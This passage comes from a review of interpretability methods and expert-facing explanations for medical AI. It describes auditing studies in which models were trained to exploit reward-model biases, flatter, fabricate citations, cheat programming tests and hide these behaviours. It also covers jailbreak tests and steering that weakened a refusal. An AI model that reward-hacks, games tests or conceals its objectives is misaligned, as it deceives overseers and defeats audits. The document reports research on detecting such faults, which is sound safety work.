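The example began with a single feature that had already been identified. In practice, the agent first has to find the relevant parts of a large network. Many localisation methods look for circuits, which are subsets of the network's connections that together perform a particular task. Existing methods mostly find circuits for general abilities, such as working out who received something in a sentence, and these circuits don't explain why the model gave one answer about one patient.

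In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) trace the connections that lead from one input to its output. They search the model itself rather than a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it, and sample candidate circuits to keep the computation manageable. On average, a circuit with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance on a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

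That greatly narrows the search, but about 40% of the performance is still missing, and the influence the GP asked about could be in the missing part. A circuit also has no labels, so the agent would know which connections mattered but not whether they carry information about age or about risk. It would still have to test them on invented patients.

### Training a model to read activations

An activation decoder could suggest hypotheses much faster, but it is hard to train because nobody has a large collection of activations labeled with correct descriptions.

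Pan, Chen and Steinhardt solved this in 2024 with LatentQA, a method that uses prompts with known properties. First, a commercial language model writes an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about it. The target model then processes a conversation under this instruction, and the researchers save its activations. The decoder, a copy of the target model with some additional trainable weights, receives these activations and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and is trained to answer correctly. In some examples, the saved activations come only from the user's message and the reply, so the decoder has to infer the instruction from its effect on those activations.

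The activations enter the decoder at placeholder positions in its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, do this by adding them to the decoder's own activations:

$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \|\mathbf{h}_i\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\|\mathbf{v}_i\|}$$

Here **h**<sub>i</sub> is the decoder's activation at placeholder *i*, **v**<sub>i</sub> is the target model's activation, and the double bars mean a vector's length. The formula rescales **v**<sub>i</sub> to the length of **h**<sub>i</sub> so that activations from different layers have a comparable effect.

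According to Barez, an advantage of this kind of training is that developers know which properties the decoder learned to detect, and therefore how far to trust it. If its answer is that the model is using hair colour, the GP can believe it to the extent that the training data covered such concepts. But the training answers mostly describe what the prompt contained, and the GP wants to know what caused the recommendation. A decoder could learn to answer "yes" whenever hair colour appears in the record, even if the model doesn't use it. To prevent this, the training data would need to include cases where the model had the information but did not use it.

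It is also unclear how well LatentQA works on activations unlike those in its training data, a limitation Barez and colleagues list. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method from its released code and trained model. The paper draws no conclusion about the method from this failure, which is sensible because other teams have trained working decoders on the same principle.

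Karvonen and colleagues tried to make decoders more general by training them on more varied tasks. They kept the LatentQA questions and added yes-or-no questions made from seven text classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. They also trained the decoder to predict, from a passage's activations, the text just before or after it. This last task uses ordinary text that needs no labelling. The full training set had about a million examples, and training a decoder for a model with 8 billion weights took only 10 hours on one specialised chip.

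They tested these decoders, which they call Activation Oracles, on models that conceal information. Another team had trained 20 models to hint at a secret word without saying it. The decoder named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. When a model was secretly following coded instructions in its prompt, the decoder identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. On two of the three tests of concealed information, the decoder matched or beat the best method that used only inputs and outputs.

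The decoder did less well with invented people. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional characters, then gave the decoder activations from a sentence that contained only a character's name. When asked for details such as the character's favourite food, the decoder was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of such questions correctly. Nobody knows how much of this knowledge can be read from the activations, so 14% may be closer to the limit than it looks. Still, when a model isn't hiding anything, asking it directly can work much better than decoding its activations.

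The decoder also gives an answer when it is uncertain, because it was not trained to express doubt. A GP would see an equally confident sentence whether the answer was based on evidence or was a guess.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, which would be especially troublesome in the surgery case. A decoder can sometimes reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from the text alone. It could recover the words "72-year-old" and report that age was a concern, as anyone who read the record might guess. The answer would sound right but contain no information about how the model used the patient's age. The test with fictional characters guards against this because their favourite foods never appear in the input, but a patient's record contains all the relevant facts, so the surgery case lacks that protection. The paper proposes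 using better conversational training data, some of it written by the target model, and feeding the decoder activations from several layers and positions at once.

### Forcing the answer through readable concepts

Huang and colleagues make the decoder's answers easier to check. Their Predictive Concept Decoder has two parts. An encoder reduces the activations to a short list of concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and a language model answers questions using only that list. For each token (a word or part of a word), the encoder computes

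$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{W}_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

where **a** is the target model's activation. The inner expression scores every concept in the dictionary, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero, and **W**<sub>emb</sub> turns the result back into a vector that the language model can process. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor the list to the answer.

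The researchers first trained the two parts together to predict how passages of web text continue. They then trained the decoder, a language model, to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user, holding back questions about gender and age for testing. With enough training text, the decoder performed as well on these questions as a LatentQA decoder, even though the LatentQA decoder had access to the full activations.

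The limit of 16 concepts applies to each token, so a patient record of 200 tokens could produce up to 3,200 entries, more than a busy doctor or most researchers would check by hand. The limit can also remove something important. Huang and colleagues tested the decoder on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When a jailbreak disguised the request as a dream, the decoder recognised what the model was about to do in 50% of cases, while all the other methods stayed below 30%. For another disguise, the decoder's success rate more than tripled when the researchers removed the limit.

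When Llama refuses a dangerous request, its response typically cites protecting the user. When the decoder was asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, its answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the readable list of the most active concepts included one whose description mentioned legal contexts. But that description also covered full stops and references to future events, so it would fit a great many prompts.

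The evidence is better in the other example, where Llama incorrectly ranks 9.11 above 9.9. The decoder's output mentioned dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. (As a date, 9/11 comes after 9/9.) Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake, which shows that the date concept affects the answer. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment for legal liability.

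### Descriptions without a question

These decoders all need training questions with known answers, but the method described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) does not. One copy of the target model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the text must contain information about the activation.

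Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure this by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}$$

where **h** is the original activation, **ĥ** the reconstruction and **h̄** the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The researchers began by training both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training, which rewarded accurate reconstruction, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

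The score doesn't measure whether the text is true. One description of a rhyming couplet falsely stated that the prompt included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. However, the researchers could only check claims about the input text. They had no comparable way to measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's reasoning, which is what a GP would ask about.

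If an unprompted description of the surgery case mentions the patient's age, that is better evidence that age mattered than an answer to the question "Did the patient's age matter?" The question itself suggests an answer, and the decoder's output can be a fabrication based on that suggestion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes in wording shifted the scores of their question-answering decoders by about 10%. It would make sense for the agent to start with open descriptions and ask specific questions later.

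The researchers use the descriptions in roughly this way, to suggest hypotheses that they then test by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the message said "champagne" instead of "vodka". The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found that someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in their original languages.

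The researchers also changed the activations to test whether the unmentioned reward was behind the even numbers in the odd-number experiment. The descriptions referred to this reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the text, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect, which is good evidence that the reward was behind the even numbers. The technique was less effective when the team edited a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and the poem changed as intended only about half the time.

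The computation required is another obstacle to using these descriptions in a live consultation. Anthropic notes that the method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

### Agents that run the experiments

Haklay and colleagues' agent designs its own experiments, but on components a researcher has already chosen. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which also looks for the features itself.

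A user might ask the system for features related to Spanish. One part of the system compares the model's activations on Spanish and other texts, and keeps features that are clearly more active on the Spanish ones. Another part tests an initial description of what each feature represents. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them all through the model. It then scores the description on seven measures, including how well another language model can use the description to predict which prompts activate the feature, and revises the description where it scored badly.

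In one case, the initial description of a feature was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the tests showed that the feature responded to informal French that happened to be about technology. In another case, unrelated descriptions did about equally well, and the agent reported that the feature had several meanings. Both results would be useful to a GP, because a system that confused French with technology might also confuse age with risk, and one that detects when a feature has several meanings could warn against disabling it.

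The overall results are less convincing than these cases. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each initial description with up to four revisions and counted how often a revision scored highest. This happened for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But with four revisions, if all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would score highest 80% of the time by chance. Gemini and Claude are therefore close to chance, and GPT-4o mini is below it. The agent also revised its descriptions to improve the same scores that were later used to compare them. These figures don't show that a typical revision is better than the original.

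Like the table of invented patients, InterpAgent concentrates on what activates a feature. It can also test whether a feature affects the output, but by default the result doesn't count towards the ranking. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran such a test in a safety example, where the agent had found a direction in the activations related to requests about explosives. Steering against this direction made the model less likely to refuse one such request, but did not affect its responses to harmless requests or its refusal of an unrelated illegal one.

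### Audits of models with planted faults

In March 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game to test whether a full investigation could find a fault planted in a model. Four teams took part without knowing what the fault was. Anthropic had trained the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes. Another listed bias was against advising people to see a doctor. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams uncovered the hidden objective.

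People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so researchers now use language models as auditors and repeat the investigation many times. According to Anthropic, an auditing agent with Natural Language Autoencoders but no access to the training data found the motive behind the odd behaviour in only 12% to 15% of attempts. This was still an improvement, because without the autoencoders it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

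The detailed results make the improvement look more fragile. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions from a later layer of the network did not mention the motive. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the invented study almost at once, and the descriptions did not help further. The descriptions also did not help the agent find significantly more of the individual biases.

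AuditBench tests auditing agents on many more faults. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, making up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into models either with examples of it or with documents describing it, and used two methods to teach the models not to admit to it. Combining these gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

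The basic agent could only chat with the model. The table shows its overall success rate with some of the additional tools:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format, with prompts by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with prompts by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with prompts by a helper model | 51.6% |
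| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads activations. Tools that do, such as sparse autoencoders and Activation Oracles, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. This supports Zhong and colleagues' warning that researchers may credit access to a model's internals for results that good prompting would have achieved.

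Some individual cases turned out differently. One model argued against AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The basic agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 when it had sparse autoencoders and 14 when it had an Activation Oracle. Two of the tools that use a helper model still did slightly better, at 15 runs each.

Several tools did well in separate tests but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. First, the agent often left tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never tried this. Second, some tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on these. Third, the agent failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model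 cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder turned up features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The same gap could exist between Barez's agent and its tools. A decoder might correctly report that the model associates age with risk, but the agent might never test whether this association affects the recommendation. However, the GP's investigation starts with more information than those in AuditBench. There, the auditing agent had no specific problem to start from, and its tools for reading activations used 50 generic prompts. The GP points to a specific recommendation that looks wrong, so the tools can read the activations behind it.

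AuditBench also doesn't measure everything a repair requires. An agent succeeds if it names the behaviour, which in the surgery case would mean noticing that the model gives too much weight to age. The GP already knows that, and the agent's score doesn't depend on whether it also finds out if age acts directly or through a concept of risk. The planted faults may also be unusually easy to find, because each came from narrow training on a single behaviour, and real faults may be more diffuse.

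The human auditors in the March 2025 game were machine learning researchers, and no domain experts took part in the later tests either. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one. A doctor might contribute most by suggesting hypotheses. For example, a GP reading replies from the model in that game might quickly notice that it avoids sending people to a doctor, even without knowing what a reward model is.

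## Putting the explanation in the expert's own terms

After testing its hypotheses, the interpretability agent has identified the parts of the network that made the recommendation depend on age. In the surgery case, Barez imagines the finding as "neurons 4523 and 4891 in layer 15, connected through attention head 12-7". (An attention head is a part of the network that moves information from one word to another.) A GP can't agree or disagree with a description like this, so the agent has to translate it into a claim she can dispute.

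### From two neurons to a sentence

Suppose the tests showed that neuron 4523 responds to old age and neuron 4891 to danger in general. Starting from the finding, the four steps of Barez's translation might then go like this:

| Stage | Result in the surgery case |
|---|---|
| Finding | Neurons 4523 and 4891 in layer 15 lowered the model's support for surgery |
| Component to concept | Old age; danger |
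| Concept to medical term | The patient's age (72); the risk of the operation |
| Terms to causal account | The patient's age raised the model's estimate of the risk, and the higher estimate led it to advise against surgery |
| Ranking by influence | Age mattered most; the strong vital signs and the localised condition counted for less |

The GP can dispute the last two rows by pointing out that this patient is fit for his age. But each step can also introduce errors that she cannot see.

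A common way to name a component is to show a language model the inputs that activate it most. Yeo, Kang and colleagues tried this on a model that uses intensive care records to predict whether a patient will die (*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, 2026). The ten strongest features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder were active for every patient, but their labels were contradictory, with the same patient having both "stable vital signs" and "hypotension requiring vasopressors" (drugs for dangerously low blood pressure). Each label seemed to describe what the patients who activated a feature most had in common, which need not be what the feature detects. A GP would struggle to catch such a mistake. Even the interpretability researchers in the *DECODE* case studies had a 30-minute tutorial before they looked for faulty labels.

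For the second step, replacing a concept with a medical term, Barez suggests translating "numerical magnitude feature" as "patient age". This is risky because if the feature responds to large numbers in general, a blood pressure of 150 would also activate it, and the new name would hide this. The agent should rule out that other large numbers activate the feature before it chooses a term.

A medical term can also add a diagnosis. Yeo and colleagues give two explanations of the same prediction. The one based on individual measurements includes the fact that the patient was sedated, which made neurological state hard to assess. The one based on named clinical concepts uses the term "profound coma" and omits the sedation, although the language model that wrote it had the same table of measurements.

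*From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) suggests how easily a wrong term can go unnoticed. It describes a system in which a language model writes formulas for patterns in tables of data and explains them in words. When the researchers shuffled the names of the variables, the system still produced fluent explanations, but they described the wrong science. Three language models acting as judges each flagged between 55 and 69 of 100 such cases, though a human specialist might have caught more.

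In the causal account, verbs such as "raised" and "led to" express claims that need their own experiments. The invented results described earlier support the account in the table, because most of age's influence passed through the risk feature, but the account omits the small part that took another route. An account can also include a judgement that no experiment produced. When Barez's system explains the diagnosis of the patient with a cough after a long flight, it reports that the model placed "disproportionate emphasis" on lung infection. Experiments can measure the emphasis, but whether it was disproportionate is a clinical question for the GP.

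The ranking depends on how the agent measures influence. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability that another patient should not have surgery, and either her age or her diabetes is enough to keep that probability high. Changing her age to 40 lowers it to 85%, and so does removing the diabetes, but doing both lowers it to 20%. Removing a note that she lives alone lowers it to 75%. If the agent changes one factor at a time, it ranks living alone first with 15 points and gives age and diabetes 5 each, so the GP would probably correct the wrong factor.

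### Where the terms come from

One source of medical terms is an ontology, a machine-readable vocabulary that also records how terms relate, for example that creatinine is a measure of kidney function. In *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, Chari (2024) built an ontology of explanations, covering 15 types and the kinds of questions each can answer. She also linked a model that predicts kidney disease to clinical guidelines on diabetes, so that a clinician could look up their guidance on a factor in the prediction. In interviews, a panel of clinicians discussed whether these additions were clinically valuable and actionable, and how they connected to patient data and medical knowledge.

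Guidelines explain why a factor matters in medicine, but the model may use it differently. In the surgery case, the system might add an accurate passage about complications in elderly patients, which would make the recommendation look well founded even though the model gave age too much weight.

Researchers can also ask experts what kind of explanation they want. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees. Forty-four of the 46 said they explain a diagnosis to colleagues by pointing to important features of the image. When asked what makes a model explainable, 86% of senior radiologists and 70% of trainees chose a focus on relevant features. They seem to want the same kind of explanation from a model that they give each other. However, their most common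 reason for wanting explanations was to have confidence and trust in the model, which an explanation could give them without exposing any errors.

In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed explanations with clinicians. Their system predicts the risk of psychosis from transcripts of a standard interview, using 943 transcripts from 581 people aged 12 to 30. It divides each transcript by the interview's 15 symptom groups. A language model summarises each part in the third person, and a classifier predicts the risk from the summaries. Sorting by symptom helped the model as well as its readers, raising one classifier's accuracy from 84% to 92%.

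The explanations use SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the words of the input. The usual displays are a bar chart of influential words and the input text with its words coloured by influence. The new formats include a chart of scores for each group of symptoms, the most influential sentence, and a short narrative written by another language model. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants rated the interpretability of each format from 1 to 5. The word chart averaged 2.18 and the coloured text 2.50, while the new formats averaged between 3.71 and 4.32. A symptom chart combined with a narrative was rated highest.

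These ratings measure preference, and the most popular formats are also further from what the classifier computed. A symptom's score is an average, so words that pushed strongly in opposite directions can cancel out. The narratives include the sentences next to an influential one, even if those sentences didn't affect the prediction. They also quote the interviewee, but the classifier's input was only a third-person summary.

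*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that analyses a small open language model in three ways, including by tracing how features lead to an output. A larger model then summarises each resulting chart in words. To check a summary, the application splits it into separate claims and compares them with the data behind the chart. Across all types of chart, 628 of 667 claims passed (94%), although the model that wrote the vaguer claims also judged them.

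This measure, which the paper calls faithfulness, shows only that the text matches the chart. To test separately whether the chart matches the model, Eidt and Feldhus disabled the features and connections they had traced, which changed the output much more than disabling random ones did.

Eidt and Feldhus also ran a study with 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. Novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 100% for the most experienced. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the explanations lowered the barriers for beginners. The study can't show this because nobody answered the questions without the explanations, so the questions may have been easy. It also doesn't show whether a doctor could use such summaries to judge a medical recommendation.

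### Scoring agreement with experts

Asking experts about every explanation is expensive, so researchers have tried to write down their knowledge once and score explanations automatically. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, did this for explanations that pick out groups of pixels, words or measurements. For images of gallbladder surgery, an expert's groups are the outlines of organs. The score for a group *ĝ* in image *x* is its overlap with the best-matching expert group *g*\*:

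$$\text{ExpertAlign}(\hat g,x)=\max_{g^*}\frac{|\hat g\cap g^*|}{|\hat g\cup g^*|}$$

If a method marks 80 pixels and 60 of them fall inside an organ of 100 pixels, the score is 60 / (80 + 100 − 60), or 0.5. The benchmark averages these scores for each pixel and then over the whole image. It covers six datasets from cosmology, psychology and medicine. Common methods for finding such groups scored poorly.

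Jin and colleagues prove that the experts' own outlines get a perfect score of 1, as long as they cover the whole image. Those outlines contain no information about any model, so an explanation can get a perfect score without showing how a model made its prediction.

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to written explanations. A language model drafted a list of criteria for each of seven tasks. Ten experts, including five surgeons and clinicians, then revised the lists, leaving about 90% of the criteria unchanged. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that being over 65 makes rapid progression and death more likely.

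To score an explanation, another language model splits it into *n* claims and discards any that the patient's data don't support or that don't help explain the prediction. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and rates each group's match with its criterion as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). A claim gets the best rating among its groups, and the explanation gets the average:

$$\text{T-FIX score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k\in K[i]}\text{ExpertAlign}(k)$$

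Here *K*[*i*] is the set of criteria whose groups include claim *i*. A claim counts as zero if the filter discards it or if it fits no criterion.

Suppose an explanation of a sepsis prediction makes four claims: the patient is 72, has a fast heart rate, looks distressed, and arrived on a Sunday. The first might score 1 and the second 0.5. The third scores 0 because the record doesn't mention distress, and the fourth scores 0 because no criterion concerns the day of the week. The explanation's score is the average, 1.5 / 4, or 0.375. If the model did rely on the day of arrival, deleting that claim would raise the score to 0.5 but hide the fault from doctors. The claim about age would score 1 even if the model gave age far too much weight.

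T-FIX measures whether an explanation contains the considerations an expert would raise. Havaldar and colleagues suggest that a low score may mean the explanation relies on things experts find irrelevant. Such a score would be a useful warning about the model only if the explanation is faithful, which T-FIX doesn't test.

They scored explanations that six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave in response to four styles of prompt. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 for recognising emotions in online comments, but only from 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis. More elaborate prompts didn't reliably help. Experts who reviewed 10 to 20 examples for each task largely agreed with the automatic ratings, though in medicine this took extra work on the scoring prompts. The scores had no consistent relationship with accuracy, so professional-sounding reasoning isn't reliable evidence to a GP that a recommendation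 is correct.

### Asking clinicians to compare explanations

Yeo and colleagues asked clinicians directly. They had built a sparse autoencoder for intensive care data in which each feature covers a few clinical variables during particular periods. A language model named the features, for example "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (very low urine output). It then wrote two explanations of the model's prediction for each of 50 patients. One was based on the five most important named concepts, and the other on 75 individual measurements identified as important using input gradients.

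Four specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, compared the explanations without knowing which was which. They judged which one identified clinical concepts better and which was more useful for deciding what to do next. Once these answers were final, they saw the analysis behind each explanation and judged which explanation represented its analysis more faithfully.

| Question | Concepts preferred | Measurements preferred | Tie | Fleiss' kappa |
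|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-level reasoning | 39 | 4 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Usefulness for action | 23 | 9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness to the analysis | 4 | 4 | 42 | −0.06 |

The counts are majority verdicts. Fleiss' kappa measures whether the raters agreed on individual patients more often than chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}$$

*P̄* is the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer, averaged over patients. *P̄<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected if the raters had answered at random, at the same overall rates. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

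On the first question, 67% of answers favoured the concepts, 20% favoured the measurements and 13% were ties. Chance agreement is therefore 0.67² + 0.20² + 0.13², or about 51%. A kappa of 0.04 means the raters agreed about 53% of the time. All four raters preferred the concepts more often than the measurements, but they hardly agreed on which patients were the exceptions.

Yeo and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to raters differing in how often they called ties. On faithfulness, one rater called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none. They add that on the first question, two raters who both picked a side agreed 68% of the time. This is weaker support than it seems, because raters who chose at random, but picked each side as often as these four did, would have agreed about 64% of the time.

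The study's design also favours the concepts on the first question. It asks which text identifies clinical concepts instead of listing abnormalities, and only one text was based on a list of named concepts. Yeo and colleagues tested the effect of the names with a language model as judge. With the names, it preferred the concepts to the measurements by 33 to 15. Without them, the result was 24 to 23. When a language model first grouped the measurements into concepts of its own, the measurements won by 39 to 11. The judge seems to have rewarded the wording more than the analysis underneath. (Clinicians might react differently, since the judge's agreement with them on individual patients was also close to chance.)

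Expert ratings can show which of two formats specialists tend to prefer, but in this study they were a poor measure of any single explanation's quality. If a hospital asked one doctor to approve each explanation, the result could depend heavily on which doctor it asked. The raters agreed on faithfulness no more than they would have by chance, even though they could see the analyses and only had to compare the texts with them. Judging whether a text is faithful to the model itself would be harder.

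### The cost of familiar concepts

Familiar wording lets an expert check an explanation. If an explanation cites kidney failure, a doctor can look at the patient's urine output and creatinine. A feature that combines a kidney measurement, the patient's eye-opening response and insulin is much harder to check. Yeo and colleagues found such a feature when they removed a training penalty that pushes each feature towards variables from a single organ system. With the penalty, 91.9% of features had at least two of their main variables in the same system, compared with 36.9% without it.

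But the tidier features were less faithful. Yeo and colleagues replaced the measurements that each version ranked as most important with other readings from the same patient, and recorded how much the prediction changed. The average change was 0.149 with the penalty and 0.184 without it, so the version with mixed features was better at finding what the model relied on. They call the difference slight, and they tested only one model on one task. Still, the difference is larger than the variation between their repeated training runs, and it suggests that the model's own groupings don't follow organ systems.

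In Barez's surgery case, the GP notices the mistake because the explanation describes reasoning she would not accept. If the agent had rephrased that reasoning as a careful assessment of frailty and operative risk, she might have accepted it. The safest translation into the expert's terms would keep the model's bad reasons as visible as its good ones.

Barez proposes testing explanations against the model's behavior, not by whether an expert likes the wording. In one test, researchers change whatever the explanation names as important and see whether the output changes as predicted. In another, they insert an unrelated concept into the model's activations and check whether the explanation mentions it. He would also ask experts comprehension questions, since a faithful explanation is of little use if the GP misreads it. Experts would start with a short summary and could request more detail.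 The first two tests could expose a fluent explanation that doesn't match what the model does, but they can't show whether a GP who reads a faithful one will notice the model's mistake.

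## Whether explanations help experts find a model's errors

In Barez's loop, the GP reads a recommendation and an explanation, then accepts the recommendation or objects to it. Only an objection starts a repair of the model. Researchers can test this step by giving experts cases with known answers and counting their objections.

### Counting objections

The error detection rate is the share of a model's errors that experts catch, and the false alarm rate is the share of its right outputs that they flag as wrong. Neither rate means much alone, because a doctor can catch every error by objecting to every recommendation, or avoid all false alarms by accepting every one. An explanation helps if it widens the gap between the two rates. If it only makes doctors more suspicious, both rates rise, and if it only makes them more trusting, both fall. A third measure, detection speed, is how long an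 expert takes to find an error, which matters to a GP who has minutes for each patient.

Barez proposes comparing his system's explanations with the model's outputs alone, the model's own reasoning, and saliency maps, which are heatmaps showing which parts of an input most influenced the output.

Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Experts catch 70 of the errors and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 right outputs:

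| | Expert objects | Expert accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Model right | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

An error detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10% sound respectable, but only 70 of the 160 objections, about 44%, are warranted. Right outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the error detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

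$$\text{share of objections that are warranted}=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

The share of objections that are warranted falls as the model improves. If the same experts review a model that is wrong in only 20 of 1,000 cases, they raise 14 warranted objections and 98 unwarranted ones, so only 12.5% of their objections are warranted.

If the choice is between surgery and no surgery, and each objection reverses the recommendation, the experts in the table correct 70 errors and introduce 90. The total rises from 100 to 120, so the patients would have done slightly better without the experts.

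That damage is limited to the patients whose cases the experts reviewed, but in Barez's loop an objection can also change the model. If each objection altered the advice for 50 later patients, the 90 unwarranted ones could affect up to 4,500 people. Their doctors would see no sign that a colleague's mistake had shaped the recommendation.

A hospital could require two experts to object before anyone changes the model. If their mistakes were independent, both would object to 49 of the errors and only 9 of the right outputs, so 84% of their joint objections would be correct. But they would miss 51 errors, compared with 30 for one expert, and their mistakes would probably not be independent if they read the same misleading explanation.

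These rates also count objections to outputs, but the repair is meant to fix the model's reasoning. When a GP objects to a correct recommendation because the model reached it for a bad reason, the objection counts as a false alarm even though the fault is real. Another GP might see that a recommendation is wrong but blame the wrong factor. That objection counts as a detection, yet it leads to a bad repair. Experts' ability to notice bad reasoning therefore has to be tested separately from their ability to notice wrong answers.

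### Clinicians and a model biased by age

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial, published in JAMA in 2023, that is similar to the surgery case. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

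Each clinician diagnosed two patients without a model and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a model trained to be reasonably accurate, and for the other three, from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas of the X-ray the model had used most. For the model biased by age, the heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

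Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it changed with each kind of help:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave about a third of the original loss.

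The clinicians were working on a familiar problem, and the heatmap highlighted bones when the question was about lungs. But it didn't show what the model had taken from the bones. To catch the fault, a clinician had to infer that the model was responding to bone density, that bone density stood for age, and that age was driving the prediction. Jabbour comments that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. Barez's system would state the conclusion in a sentence, "the patient's age raised the estimated risk", but the trial can't show whether clinicians would act on that. The trial does cast doubt on a hope behind guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which asks developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

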